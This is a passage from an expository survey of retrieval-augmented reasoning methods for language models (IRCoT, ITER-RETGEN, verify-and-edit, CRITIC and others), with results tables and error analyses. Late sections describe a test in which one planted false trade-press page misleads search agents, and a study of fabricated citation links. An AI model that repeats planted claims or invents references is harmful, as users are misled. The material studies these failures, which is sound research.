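4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is:" or the model has taken eight steps.
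5. Pass the question and the collected paragraphs to a separate reader, which writes the answer.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate this with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster. The first search finds its Wikipedia page, which does not mention the country. The model writes that Mack Rides manufactured it, and a search with this sentence can find the page on Mack Rides. The next sentence is that Mack Rides is a German company, so the answer is Germany. (The same question is among the hand-written examples in the prompt, so this is a demonstration of the method and not a test result.)

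The separate reader is the same language model with a new prompt. It reasons afresh from the collected paragraphs, without the sentences that guided the search, so a false sentence from the search phase can affect the answer only through the paragraphs it caused the search to retrieve. This gives the model a chance to correct itself, which neither ReAct nor self-ask has built in.

Trivedi and colleagues also tried taking the answer directly from the reasoning chain written during the search, instead of having a separate reader answer from the retrieved paragraphs. With GPT-3, this lowered F1 on MuSiQue from 36.5 to 31.5, though it made little difference on some other datasets. With Flan-T5-XXL, Google's open 11-billion-parameter model, it lowered F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 66.5 to 60.9.

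### How much better is this than one search?

To measure the benefit, Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search on the original question. Both used the same retriever, which matches words, and both could return at most 15 paragraphs. They tuned each method on 100 questions per set and tested it on 500 others. Recall here is the share of the needed paragraphs that the search found. These are the results with GPT-3:

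| Test set | Gain in recall (points) | Answer F1, one search | Answer F1, IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.6 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 21.2 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

Both methods could retrieve at most 15 paragraphs, so the gains in recall came from better queries rather than more text. Answer F1 rose by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 13.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.1 on MuSiQue. Trivedi and colleagues also found fewer factual errors in the reasoning.

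IIRC is the exception. Its questions concern a passage that lacks some of the necessary information, so the system has to find the rest on other Wikipedia pages. IRCoT found far more of the right paragraphs, but GPT-3's answers did not improve. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had probably already learned the relevant facts. Their results support this, because it scored 52.1 without search, slightly higher than with either retrieval method. Flan-T5-XXL, which is much smaller and presumably stores fewer facts, gained 2.5 points from IRCoT. Every version also received the main passage, which may have narrowed the differences.

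The size of the gains on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue also needs some caution. Trivedi and colleagues assembled the searchable text for these sets from the paragraphs that came with the questions, about 430,000 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 139,000 for MuSiQue. HotpotQA's collection has over five million, so the 7.1-point gain there is the best guide to what the method might do on something like the whole of Wikipedia.

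IRCoT doesn't require a very large model. Flan-T5 with 3 billion weights scored higher with IRCoT than GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, did with one search. Even the smallest Flan-T5, with 0.2 billion weights, found more of the needed paragraphs with IRCoT than with one search, but its answers did not improve. The gains also held when the examples in the prompt came from a different question set. Anyone can rerun the Flan-T5 experiments, but OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-3 used in the paper.

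### ITER-RETGEN searches with a whole draft

Shao and colleagues proposed a simpler loop, ITER-RETGEN, in which the model doesn't stop to search in the middle of its reasoning. It writes a complete draft, and the draft becomes part of the next query. If q is the question, yₜ the model's output in round t and D(·) the paragraphs that a query returns, then

yₜ = M(D(yₜ₋₁ + q), q)

where M is the language model and the plus sign means joining two texts. There is no draft in the first round, so the query is just q. In each later round, the model receives the question and the new paragraphs, but not its previous draft.

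One example asks for the height of the player who won the 2015 AFL Rising Star award, an Australian football prize. The first search finds that Jesse Hogan won it but not how tall he is. The model still drafts an answer, giving his height as 198 cm. The second search uses this draft as its query and finds Hogan's page because the draft contains his name. The model then corrects the height to 195 cm.

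Nearly all the benefit of repeated retrieval comes from the second round. On HotpotQA, the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer for 49.5% of questions in the first round and 66.1% in the second, but never more than 67.1% in seven rounds. The other three multi-hop datasets showed the same pattern. But most of these questions have only two hops, so the gains may not level off as early on questions with more hops.

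A draft can also misdirect the search. Shao and colleagues examined 20 HotpotQA questions that ITER-RETGEN answered incorrectly after two rounds. Retrieval was the problem in 13 of them, and in 10 of those 13 the first draft's reasoning was completely wrong.

*RICE-PO* (2026) describes a newer system with a similar idea. Its model writes a summary after each search and uses it as the next query. The model is instructed to take a different angle each time and not to repeat its earlier wording, so it should be less likely to keep retrieving the same documents.

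### What makes a good query?

The four methods would search for quite different things to find the same fact. The table compares them on the Lost Gravity question, at the point where the model has found the manufacturer but not the country. The queries are illustrations, and the draft in the last row contains a deliberate mistake.

| Method | Type of query | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A page name | Mack Rides |
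| Self-ask | A sub-question | In which country is Mack Rides based? |
| IRCoT | The latest sentence of reasoning | Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity. |
| ITER-RETGEN | The original question and a whole draft | In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured? Mack Rides manufactured it. Mack Rides is a Swiss company. So the answer is Switzerland. |

A page name is precise, but the search fails if no page has that name. A sub-question is the only one of these queries that describes the missing fact. IRCoT searches with the sentence the model has just stated as fact, which works because that sentence happens to contain the name needed for the next step. A whole draft gives the broadest search because it includes a guess at every step, but those guesses also bring in the most unsupported material.

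In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he actually attended the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. Searching with the question "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" avoids this problem because the question doesn't contain the mistake.

They also compared types of query, keeping the model, retriever and task examples the same as far as possible. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match was 39.0 when the previous sentence was the query and 47.8 with sub-questions. The difference is large for a test of up to 500 questions, and it fits their argument that earlier text may not reflect what the model is about to write. But this is not a fair test of IRCoT as a whole, because their version discarded the old paragraphs after each search and had no separate reader,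 while IRCoT keeps its paragraphs and relies on the reader to put them together. 2WikiMultiHopQA may also favor sub-questions, because Trivedi and colleagues suspect that its questions break down in only a few, easily predicted ways.

### Where the results go

The program also has to put the retrieved text somewhere in the model's input. ReAct places each result directly after the search that produced it, so the input stays in chronological order. IRCoT collects all the retrieved paragraphs above the question and keeps the reasoning together below it. ITER-RETGEN also puts the paragraphs above the question, but replaces them in each round.

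*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran et al., 2023) uses self-ask with the evidence for every sub-question at the beginning of the prompt. Yoran and colleagues found that moving the evidence there improved accuracy for all their baselines.

Shao and colleagues adopted this layout for self-ask, and their comparison with ReAct is a fairly clean test of it. Their version of ReAct has the same follow-up questions and intermediate answers as their self-ask, but puts the paragraphs after each follow-up question instead of at the top. Judged accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 55.9 with the paragraphs at the top and 45.9 with them after each question. On HotpotQA the difference was smaller, 64.8 against 61.1.

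None of these papers establishes why the position matters. One plausible reason is that inserting five paragraphs after every question puts more text between the reasoning steps the model has to connect. Consistent with this, *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) reports that its version of self-ask did better on two question sets when the prompt repeated the question before the long retrieved passages.

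## How does verify-and-edit check and rewrite an answer's reasoning?

Unlike ReAct, self-ask and IRCoT, verify-and-edit starts searching only after the model has finished reasoning. Ruochen Zhao and colleagues, who presented the method in *Verify-and-Edit*, were inspired by how a person who is unsure of an answer searches for a supporting fact before giving it.

### The algorithm

1. Sample five chains of thought for the question, all from memory.
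2. Find the answer with the most agreement among the chains. If its agreement score is at least 3 out of 5, return it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, take the chain behind the best-scoring answer and go through it sentence by sentence. For each sentence, the model writes a verifying question, a search system fetches text, and the model answers the question from that text. This answer replaces the sentence.
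4. Give the model the original question together with the rewritten chain, and have it answer again.

One test question asks how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and her Merry Men* has written. The model's chain stated that Tony Robinson wrote the sitcom and that he has written seven children's books. The two verifying questions were who wrote the sitcom and how many children's books Tony Robinson has written. Google returned a sentence giving the number as 16, so the model rewrote its second sentence to match and correctly answered 16.

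The last step can also correct a reasoning error. Another question asks which brand's comic character inspired a song on the 1977 album by the band Suicide. The model identified the character as Spider-Man, from Marvel Comics, and answered "Spider-Man", which was the wrong character and not a brand. The search changed Spider-Man to Ghost Rider. When the model answered again, it gave the brand, Marvel Comics.

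A chain of k sentences needs k searches and 2k + 1 further calls to the model, so a typical two-sentence chain needs two searches and five calls. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of editing one FEVER item at $0.014, compared with $0.017 for ReAct, or about 700 and 850 tokens at the price they paid for GPT-3. Verify-and-edit saved more by revising only about 40% of items, whereas ReAct searches for every item. However, verify-and-edit also has to sample five chains for every item, even those it doesn't edit.

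### Why the query has to be a question

Suppose somebody asks for the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the model writes that this president is John Kennedy, when it is actually Barack Obama. Searching with the model's sentence would probably return pages about Kennedy, as with the sentence about Joe Biden's university.

Asking "When is John Kennedy's birthday?" is a little better. His birth year, 1917, shows that the sentence is false but doesn't identify the right president. Zhao and colleagues want the model to ask "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?" This question includes the date the user gave and leaves out the name that came from the model's memory, so its answer can replace the false sentence.

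To write such a question, the model has to distinguish what the user supplied from what it added. The prompt therefore includes the original question, the sentence and two worked examples.

### How much did it gain?

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with a later version of GPT-3 and four sources of evidence. One source was the search component of DrQA, an older question-answering system. They scored answers on the question sets by exact match and on FEVER by accuracy.

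| Source of evidence | HotpotQA subset | 2WikiMultiHopQA | FEVER subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-consistency) | 31.2 | 27.7 | 52.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 33.1 | 53.6 |
| DrQA | 36.0 | 31.1 | 53.3 |
| Google | 37.7 | 33.6 | 53.9 |
| The dataset's own paragraphs | 56.8 | 37.2 | – |

Every source improved results on every dataset, and Google was the best of the three real search systems. On the two question sets, the gains over plain chain of thought are slightly smaller than the gains over voting, because a single chain did slightly better than voting, scoring 31.8 on HotpotQA and 28.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

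The test sets were deliberately hard. The HotpotQA subset comes from *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), which used 125 questions that an earlier GPT-3 model got right and 125 that it got wrong. Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 FEVER claims the same way, so plain chain of thought scored exactly 50.0 on them. Their method has more to correct on such sets, and they acknowledge that it usually gains more on harder ones. The gains are also small in absolute terms. With Google, the method gains about 16 questions on HotpotQA and 19 claims on FEVER.

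Verify-and-edit produced smaller gains when Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) retested it on the newer GPT-3.5-turbo in *Chain-of-Knowledge*. With six examples in the prompt, it raised self-consistency's HotpotQA score from 33.4 to 34.4, only matching plain chain of thought. With three examples, it raised FEVER accuracy from 59.9 to 60.6. On a set of biology questions, it lowered accuracy from 82.2 to 78.9 with six examples. Li and colleagues were presenting a successor, so they had a reason to show room for improvement, but four of them had also worked on verify-and-edit and at least knew how to run it.

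### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

With the same model and editing procedure, replacing Google with the dataset's own paragraphs raised the HotpotQA score by 19 points to 56.8, about three times the gain from using Google. Evidently, most of the possible gain from editing on these questions was lost because the search didn't return the right text.

The supplied paragraphs help more than a perfect search engine would, though. Each HotpotQA question in this subset comes with only four short paragraphs, two necessary and two misleading, which Ye and Durrett had trimmed to the relevant sentences. Even a verifying question about the wrong person draws on these same four paragraphs, so the necessary text is always available. On the web, that question would retrieve different text. Some of the 19 points therefore come from the quality of the questions mattering less when the paragraphs are supplied.

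On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the supplied paragraphs beat Google by only 3.6 points, so something other than search must have been holding the score down there.

Even 56.8% is low for a model with such easy access to the evidence. When Ye and Durrett put the paragraphs for these HotpotQA questions in the prompt from the start, an older version of GPT-3 that reasoned before answering got 82.4% right. The comparison is approximate because the two papers may have marked answers differently, but the gap is more than 25 points. A likely reason is that verify-and-edit, like self-consistency, leaves a wrong answer alone when most of the chains agree on it. In an example from *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 gave the same wrong nationality for an actor in four chains out of five.

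### Is the logic of a faulty chain usually sound?

Verify-and-edit replaces the facts in a chain of reasoning but relies on the chain's structure. Zhao and colleagues justify this by observing that the reasoning in the chains they examined seemed "generally intact" even when facts were wrong, though they give no count.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) provides one. Annotators labeled every step in 1,002 chains from three models, including the version of GPT-3 that Zhao and colleagues used. They judged whether Wikipedia paragraphs supported each factual step. For logical steps, they assumed the stated facts were true and judged only whether the conclusion followed. For example, a chain passes the logic test if it gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million and concludes that Texas has more, even though the Texas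 figure is wrong.

In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step lacked full support, while 18.5% contained a logical error. Unsupported steps aren't necessarily false, because the search may have missed the evidence. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of them by hand, 19 were false. A quarter of their questions also asked for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, and Wikipedia seldom covers these. If about half of the chains with unsupported steps contain a false statement, factual errors affect roughly twice as many chains as logical errors do.

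Ye and Durrett found a similar ratio on the HotpotQA subset. With the paragraphs in the prompt, 79.6% of an earlier GPT-3 model's explanations were factually correct and 91.2% led to the answer the model gave. In one of the inconsistent cases, the model correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then answered that Atzerodt was older, an error that looking up the dates again would not fix.

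So the assumption is reasonable, but it fails in roughly one chain in ten to one in five. Verify-and-edit doesn't separately check that the final answer follows from the edited chain. Adding such a check wouldn't have been easy with the models of the time. Jacovi and colleagues also tested language models as checkers, and GPT-3 scored 81.4 at judging whether a paragraph supported a step but 59.4 at judging whether a step followed logically.

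### What happens when the plan is wrong?

A chain of reasoning can consist of valid inferences and still address the wrong questions. *D²Plan* (2026) classifies a breakdown of a question as faulty if, for example, its sub-questions stray from the original question or don't cover what the answer requires. Verify-and-edit has trouble with both faults because it takes its plan from the chain it is correcting.

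Li and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a question about the birth year of the Argentine actor who directed *El Tio Disparate*. The model's first sentence names the director as Fernando Birri instead of Palito Ortega. Verify-and-edit can correct that sentence, but it writes each verifying question from the original sentence without using the other corrections, so its second question is still about Birri. The edited chain then names Ortega as the director but gives Birri's birth year.

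Checking each sentence against evidence doesn't reveal this kind of error, since every sentence may be true. *THOR* (2026) gives the example of a question about which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. A reasoning chain that confuses the author with Peter Jackson, who directed the films, can then describe Jackson's education accurately, and a checker that looks only at that step will accept it.

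Answering again from the edited reasoning sometimes gives the right result even when one of the edits doesn't help. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the question was which show other than *Hello Ross* the comedian Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016. The model's chain named *The Tonight Show* and then described it as a talk show hosted by Jimmy Fallon. The search corrected the show in the first sentence to *Chelsea Does*. The second verifying question was which talk show Fallon hosts, and it produced a true but irrelevant sentence. The model still answered *Chelsea Does*, which it could do because the corrected first sentence contained the answer. In the *El Tio Disparate* case, by contrast, Ortega's birth year appears nowhere in the chain.

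A missing step is harder to repair, because the method replaces sentences one for one and never adds any. Suppose the question is whether Brad Peyton needed to know about seismology, and the reasoning chain defines seismology but doesn't mention his earthquake film. The edited chain still won't mention the film, no matter how good the search engine is.

Estimates of the share of errors caused by planning vary widely. *PRISM* (2025), which splits multi-hop questions into parts, examined 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and traced 8% to a bad split. *PRoH* (2025), which plans searches over a graph of facts, attributed 33% of its errors to planning. These shares depend on how well the rest of each system works, so neither transfers directly to verify-and-edit.

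Two later methods let the plan change. Chain-of-Knowledge, the successor by Li and colleagues, corrects the first sentence, then has the model write a new second sentence based on the correction. In the *El Tio Disparate* example, the new sentence is about Ortega. Chain-of-Knowledge scored 34.1 on HotpotQA with three examples in the prompt, against 31.8 for verify-and-edit. It could also consult Wikidata and tables, so the order of correction may not explain the whole improvement.

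EditCoT, the method in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, goes further and rewrites the whole chain. It compares each sentence with retrieved facts, and when it finds a conflict, a specially trained model writes a new chain and the check starts again. On 300 multi-hop questions about altered facts, accuracy with a small Llama 3 model fell from 40.3% to 29.7% when the untrained model did the rewriting. EditCoT also searches with the suspect sentence itself. This was a mistake in the Kennedy example, but it makes sense here because some of EditCoT's collections pair each outdated fact with its replacement, and the outdated sentence is the best way to find the pair.

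### Two relatives that check the answer

Chain-of-Verification and CRITIC, both from 2023, also start from a finished draft. They differ from verify-and-edit mainly in what they check and where they get their evidence.

| Method | What it checks | What it checks with | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify-and-edit | Each sentence of the reasoning | Wikipedia or web search | When the sampled chains disagree |
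| Chain-of-Verification | Facts in the drafted answer | The model's own memory | Always |
| CRITIC | The answer as a whole, with its reasoning | Google, a Python interpreter or a toxicity scorer | Always, in repeated rounds |

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, list questions that would test the draft's facts, answer those questions and then revise the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born, so the revised list could leave her out.

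A model can correct itself without any new information because it often fails to use what it has learned when it writes a long answer. When Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

The method works better when the model can't see its draft while it answers those questions, since it tends to repeat what it has already written. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on biographies, using an automatic fact-checker to measure the share of stated facts that were correct. The share was 55.9% for the draft and 60.8% when the model did all the checking in one prompt with the draft in view. It rose to 63.7% with a separate prompt for each question, and to 71.4% with a further step that compared each answer with the draft. Open questions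 worked better than yes-or-no questions because the model tended to agree with any fact put to it. Zhao and colleagues avoid naming Kennedy for a similar reason.

Much of this improvement comes from deleting content. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3 on average. Based on the shares above, correct facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 and false ones from about 7.3 to 3.5, which is a worthwhile exchange in a biography. On the lists of names, the best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also removed more than a third of the correct ones.

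Chain-of-Verification can't help when the model has never learned the fact or has learned it wrongly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which is about engineering questions, warns that the method may then confirm a wrong answer. The paper combines the method with retrieval, as Dhuliawala and colleagues had suggested.

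*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses outside tools to check and correct a model's answers. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, then checks whether the answer is plausible and true, searching Google as it goes. It writes a critique and a corrected answer, and repeats this for up to three rounds or until the answer stops changing. For mathematics, the model writes a program, and the critique includes the Python interpreter's error messages and results. For offensive text, the critique is a score from an automatic toxicity detector.

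Gou and colleagues also ran CRITIC without the tools, so the model had to invent its own evidence. On 500 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3's exact match rose from 33.7 to 38.7 with Google but only to 34.9 without it. GPT-3.5-turbo's rose from 32.7 to 40.3 with Google and to 33.1 without it. Most of the gain came from the search results. In the toxicity test, correcting the text without the detector made it slightly more toxic.

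These results are consistent with Chain-of-Verification, which has the model answer many small questions about a long answer. CRITIC's HotpotQA answers are short, so a model gains less by splitting them up.

CRITIC revises every answer, including those that were already right. Gou and colleagues tested the effect of this by using the reference answers to restrict corrections to wrong answers. GPT-3's HotpotQA score rose from 38.7 to 43.1, so the ordinary version lost 4.4 points by making correct answers wrong. This is the best argument for leaving confident answers alone, as verify-and-edit does.

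### Checking answers in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still follow the same outline of draft, check and revise. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a critic model gives a refining model feedback on a response. A survey, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), cites tests on reasoning tasks in which a second attempt without outside feedback preserved errors or introduced new ones. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) says that methods with retrieval often depend on a single search channel, so they miss whatever that channel doesn't cover.

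Some recent work limits what the checker may change. The method in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) splits an answer into single facts, retrieves web pages for each, and edits a fact only if the best passage conflicts with it. This reduces unnecessary edits, but an invented fact can stay in the answer if the search finds nothing that contradicts it.

*CounterRefine* (2026) addresses the problem of spoiled answers. It searches for evidence using the draft answer, then has the model either keep or revise that answer. A revision must come with a quotation from the evidence. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, check the revision's form and whether its words occur in the quotation. If the revision fails, the system returns the draft. These rules would block an answer that the model had made up, but an answer supported by a real quotation about the wrong person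 could still pass.

In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), the model receives its own reasoning with each sentence rated reliable, unreliable or impossible to verify. It must base the facts in its revised answer only on the reliable sentences, without adding any of its own. For the question about Tony Robinson, this could remove the false claim of seven books but could not supply the correct number, 16. The revision would count as an improvement when scored by the share of stated facts that are true, but not by exact match, which would stay at zero.

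## Which errors do these methods remove, and which do they add?

Searching removes many of a model's invented facts but adds new ways to fail. A search can return nothing useful, the model can repeat itself, and a page can be wrong. The best early evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who read 200 of PaLM's HotpotQA transcripts, half from chain of thought and half from ReAct. In each half, about 50 answers matched the reference and 50 did not.

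### What the transcripts contained

Hallucination caused 56% of the failures in the chain-of-thought transcripts and none of those in ReAct's. One question asked when an organization in the Bronx first published a certain scientific journal. Using chain of thought, the model answered 1916 without naming the journal or the organization, but the reference answer was 1909.

But reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures with chain of thought to 47% with ReAct. In one chain of thought, the model gave the birth years of the basketball players Danny Green and James Worthy as 1987 and 1961, then concluded that Green was older. In a ReAct run, the model had to find the middle name of an actress who appeared in *Hairspray* with nine other people, all named in the question. It started searching for the nine people one at a time instead of looking up the show, and could not have finished within the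 seven-step limit.

Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. One run searched for "goddess frigg", which isn't a Wikipedia page title. The tool suggested "Frigg" and the model wrote that it would try that, but the run still failed. The question was also so garbled that a person might have failed too. In the remaining failures, just under 30% for each method, the answer was correct but worded differently from the reference.

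Yao and colleagues also found invented facts or faulty reasoning behind 14% of correct answers with chain of thought and 6% with ReAct. In one chain of thought, the model gave 1873 as the founding year of Vanderbilt University and 1836 for Emory University, stated that Vanderbilt came first, and then correctly answered "Emory University". In one ReAct run, the model was asked which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. Its first search found a district of Venice and its second found nothing. It then recalled a 2013 film called *About Time* and correctly chose *San Marco*, without having learned anything about either game.

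### How common is each error overall?

These percentages describe right and wrong answers separately. To get shares of all answers, they have to be combined with the scores on the whole test. Chain of thought matched the reference on 29.4% of questions and missed on 70.6%, while ReAct matched on 27.4% and missed on 72.6%. Hallucination therefore affected roughly this share of all answers:

- Chain of thought: 0.56 × 70.6 + 0.14 × 29.4 ≈ 44%
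- ReAct: 0 × 72.6 + 0.06 × 27.4 ≈ 2%

The same calculation for every label gives the following picture:

| Outcome, as a share of all answers | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference, with sound facts and reasoning | 25% | 26% |
| Matched the reference, with invented facts or faulty reasoning | 4% | 2% |
| Correct, but worded differently | 20% | 21% |
| Wrong because of hallucination | 40% | 0% |
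| Wrong because of a reasoning error | 11% | 34% |
| Wrong because of an unhelpful search | – | 17% |

ReAct reduced wrong answers caused by hallucination by about 40 percentage points but increased other wrong answers by about the same amount, so it nearly eliminated invented facts without improving its score. Both methods were right about 49% of the time when correct answers in different words are counted.

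The exchange may still be worthwhile, because a failed search or a loop is easy to see in a transcript, while an invented date looks just like a real one. A program can also detect some failed searches and loops and try another method.

Samples of 50 are small, so the margin of error on the 56% is about plus or minus 14 points, and a true hallucination rate of up to about 6% could easily produce none in 50 failures. The increase in reasoning errors is too large to be chance, but the difference among correct answers is only about seven transcripts against three. Not all the samples can have been exactly 50, because any share of 50 is an even percentage and ReAct's figures include 47%, 23% and 29%.

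Each failure also has only one label, which can hide a second problem. Yao and colleagues give one ReAct run as an example of a correct answer worded differently from the reference answer. The question was the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. The model searched for Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli", while the reference answer was "Israel-American". But Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler usually get credit for the first dictator game. The model seems to have reached a nearly correct nationality through the wrong man, so ReAct's true rate of unsupported claims is probably somewhat above zero.

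### Hand checks of IRCoT and verify-and-edit

Trivedi and colleagues checked the facts in reasoning that GPT-3 wrote without search, with one search and with IRCoT. They took 40 questions from each of four test sets and counted a chain of reasoning as faulty if any sentence before the final answer was false. Chains written without search were faulty most often, and those written with IRCoT least often. IRCoT produced 50% fewer faulty chains than a single search on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

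One example in the IRCoT paper asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. Without search, GPT-3 wrongly named the band The The as the performer, then gave London as the city and the Tower of London as the castle. With one search, it correctly identified the performer as the singer Jane Siberry. IRCoT went on to find her birthplace, Toronto, and its castle, Casa Loma. A single search tends to prevent errors at the start of a reasoning chain, while IRCoT can also prevent later ones because it searches again before the later sentences.

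These reductions are based on few chains, since each set had 40 questions, and they measure false statements, not wrong answers. Still, it is useful that a second group, using another model and an ordinary retriever, also found that searching during the reasoning reduces false statements.

The human study in *Verify-and-Edit* is weaker evidence. For each of 50 HotpotQA questions, two volunteers compared a reasoning chain from self-consistency and one from verify-and-edit with Google. They used Google to check which chain had the more accurate facts, spending about a minute and a half per question. They preferred verify-and-edit in 53% of comparisons and self-consistency in 17%, and called the other 30% ties.

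The two volunteers often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people choosing at random with the same split of answers (53%, 17% and 30%) would agree on about 40% of questions, so this kappa means the volunteers agreed on about 55%.

The share of ties, only 30%, is also surprisingly low. Verify-and-edit changes only about 40% of chains, so most pairs in a random sample of all questions should have been identical. The sample therefore probably consisted mainly of edited chains. If so, the study supports the claim that editing usually improves the facts in a chain, but not that verify-and-edit improves most of a model's answers.

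### Getting stuck

Yao and colleagues describe one frequent error as specific to ReAct. The model keeps repeating the same thought and action and getting the same observation. They count these loops as reasoning errors without giving a separate figure, and suspect that greedy decoding contributes to them.

That explanation is plausible, because a model that always picks the most likely continuation never tries another action by chance. Each repetition also adds another copy of the step to the input, and language models are good at continuing patterns. A failed search makes this worse because it gives the model nothing new to reason from.

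Loops also occur in runs without ReAct's kind of thoughts. In the text-based household game, one task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. A version that wrote no thoughts picked up the knife and tried to clean it without first going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the model circled between the countertops, repeating the same commands. Another version, which wrote only short notes on its current goal, treated the dirty knife as clean, put it down, and then kept trying to put it down again. ReAct completed this task because it wrote a thought identifying the sink as the next place to go.

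A step limit ends a loop but doesn't supply an answer, so one of the combined methods switches to self-consistency when ReAct runs out of steps.

### One false page

Wikipedia is fairly safe to search, but a model searching the open web may find a page that is relevant, well written and wrong. *DRNoise* (2026) tests newer models on this problem with 100 constructed research tasks. In one task, the model must identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, Brindle Components, so the model has to combine certificate records with delivery records. A second set of records leads to the same answer.

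Each model attempts every task twice. The second time, the searchable collection still contains all the true records, but also a short trade-press article that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication. The models work in a loop like ReAct's, with up to 100 steps and five documents per search.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Previously correct tasks now answered with the false claim |
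|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

One page with a false claim, among thousands of pages, cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points. Nearly all the answers that became wrong repeated that claim, so the page misled the models rather than simply confusing them. With GPT-5.4 in a different research framework, MiroFlow, accuracy fell by 48 points.

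A model can fail here in two ways: it can stop before finding records that refute the page, or it can find them and believe the page anyway. *DRNoise* puts this into a formula for the probability of giving the false answer:

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here r is the probability that the model finds a refutation before it stops, δ₀ is the probability that it gives the false answer if it hasn't found one, and δ₁ is the probability that it gives the false answer if it has.

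Stopping early can cause many false answers by itself. Suppose a model always rejects the false page once it has found a refutation, so that δ₁ = 0, but finding one takes m more steps. If the model has a probability s of stopping and accepting the page before each step, the probability of a false answer is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is 67%. A larger search budget wouldn't help because the model stops before reaching the limit.

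In the transcripts, models that adopted the false answer had usually searched less and seen fewer of the relevant records, but some had already retrieved the decisive evidence against it. General instructions to verify claims reduced the problem but did not solve it.

The test is deliberately harsh, since the false page always states its answer directly while the evidence for the true answer is scattered across several records. On the real web, a direct statement in the trade press is often correct, so accepting it is a reasonable shortcut. The results show that a model able to work out the right answer may still accept a false one stated on a page, but they don't predict how often this will happen in ordinary use.

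### Links to pages that never existed

Many search agents now write long reports with a link after each claim. Developers often call these deep research agents. Readers can use the links to check the report, as long as the links work.

Models invented references long before they could search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites an early test in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. To find out whether search had ended the problem, Rao and colleagues examined about 23,000 links from two deep research agents and eight models with ordinary web search, all answering the same 100 research questions.

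Rao and colleagues test each link with a program that first requests the page. If the request fails, the program looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed and the link has gone stale. If there is no copy, they classify the link as hallucinated.

By this test, 5% to 18% of the links were dead, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. These are five of the ten systems:

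| System | Links | Dead | Apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, web search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, web search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Of the links given by the two deep research agents, 10.7% had apparently never existed, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, which was better than the average search model. It is more informative to compare Gemini's deep research agent with the same model using ordinary search. The agent invented links almost three times as often.

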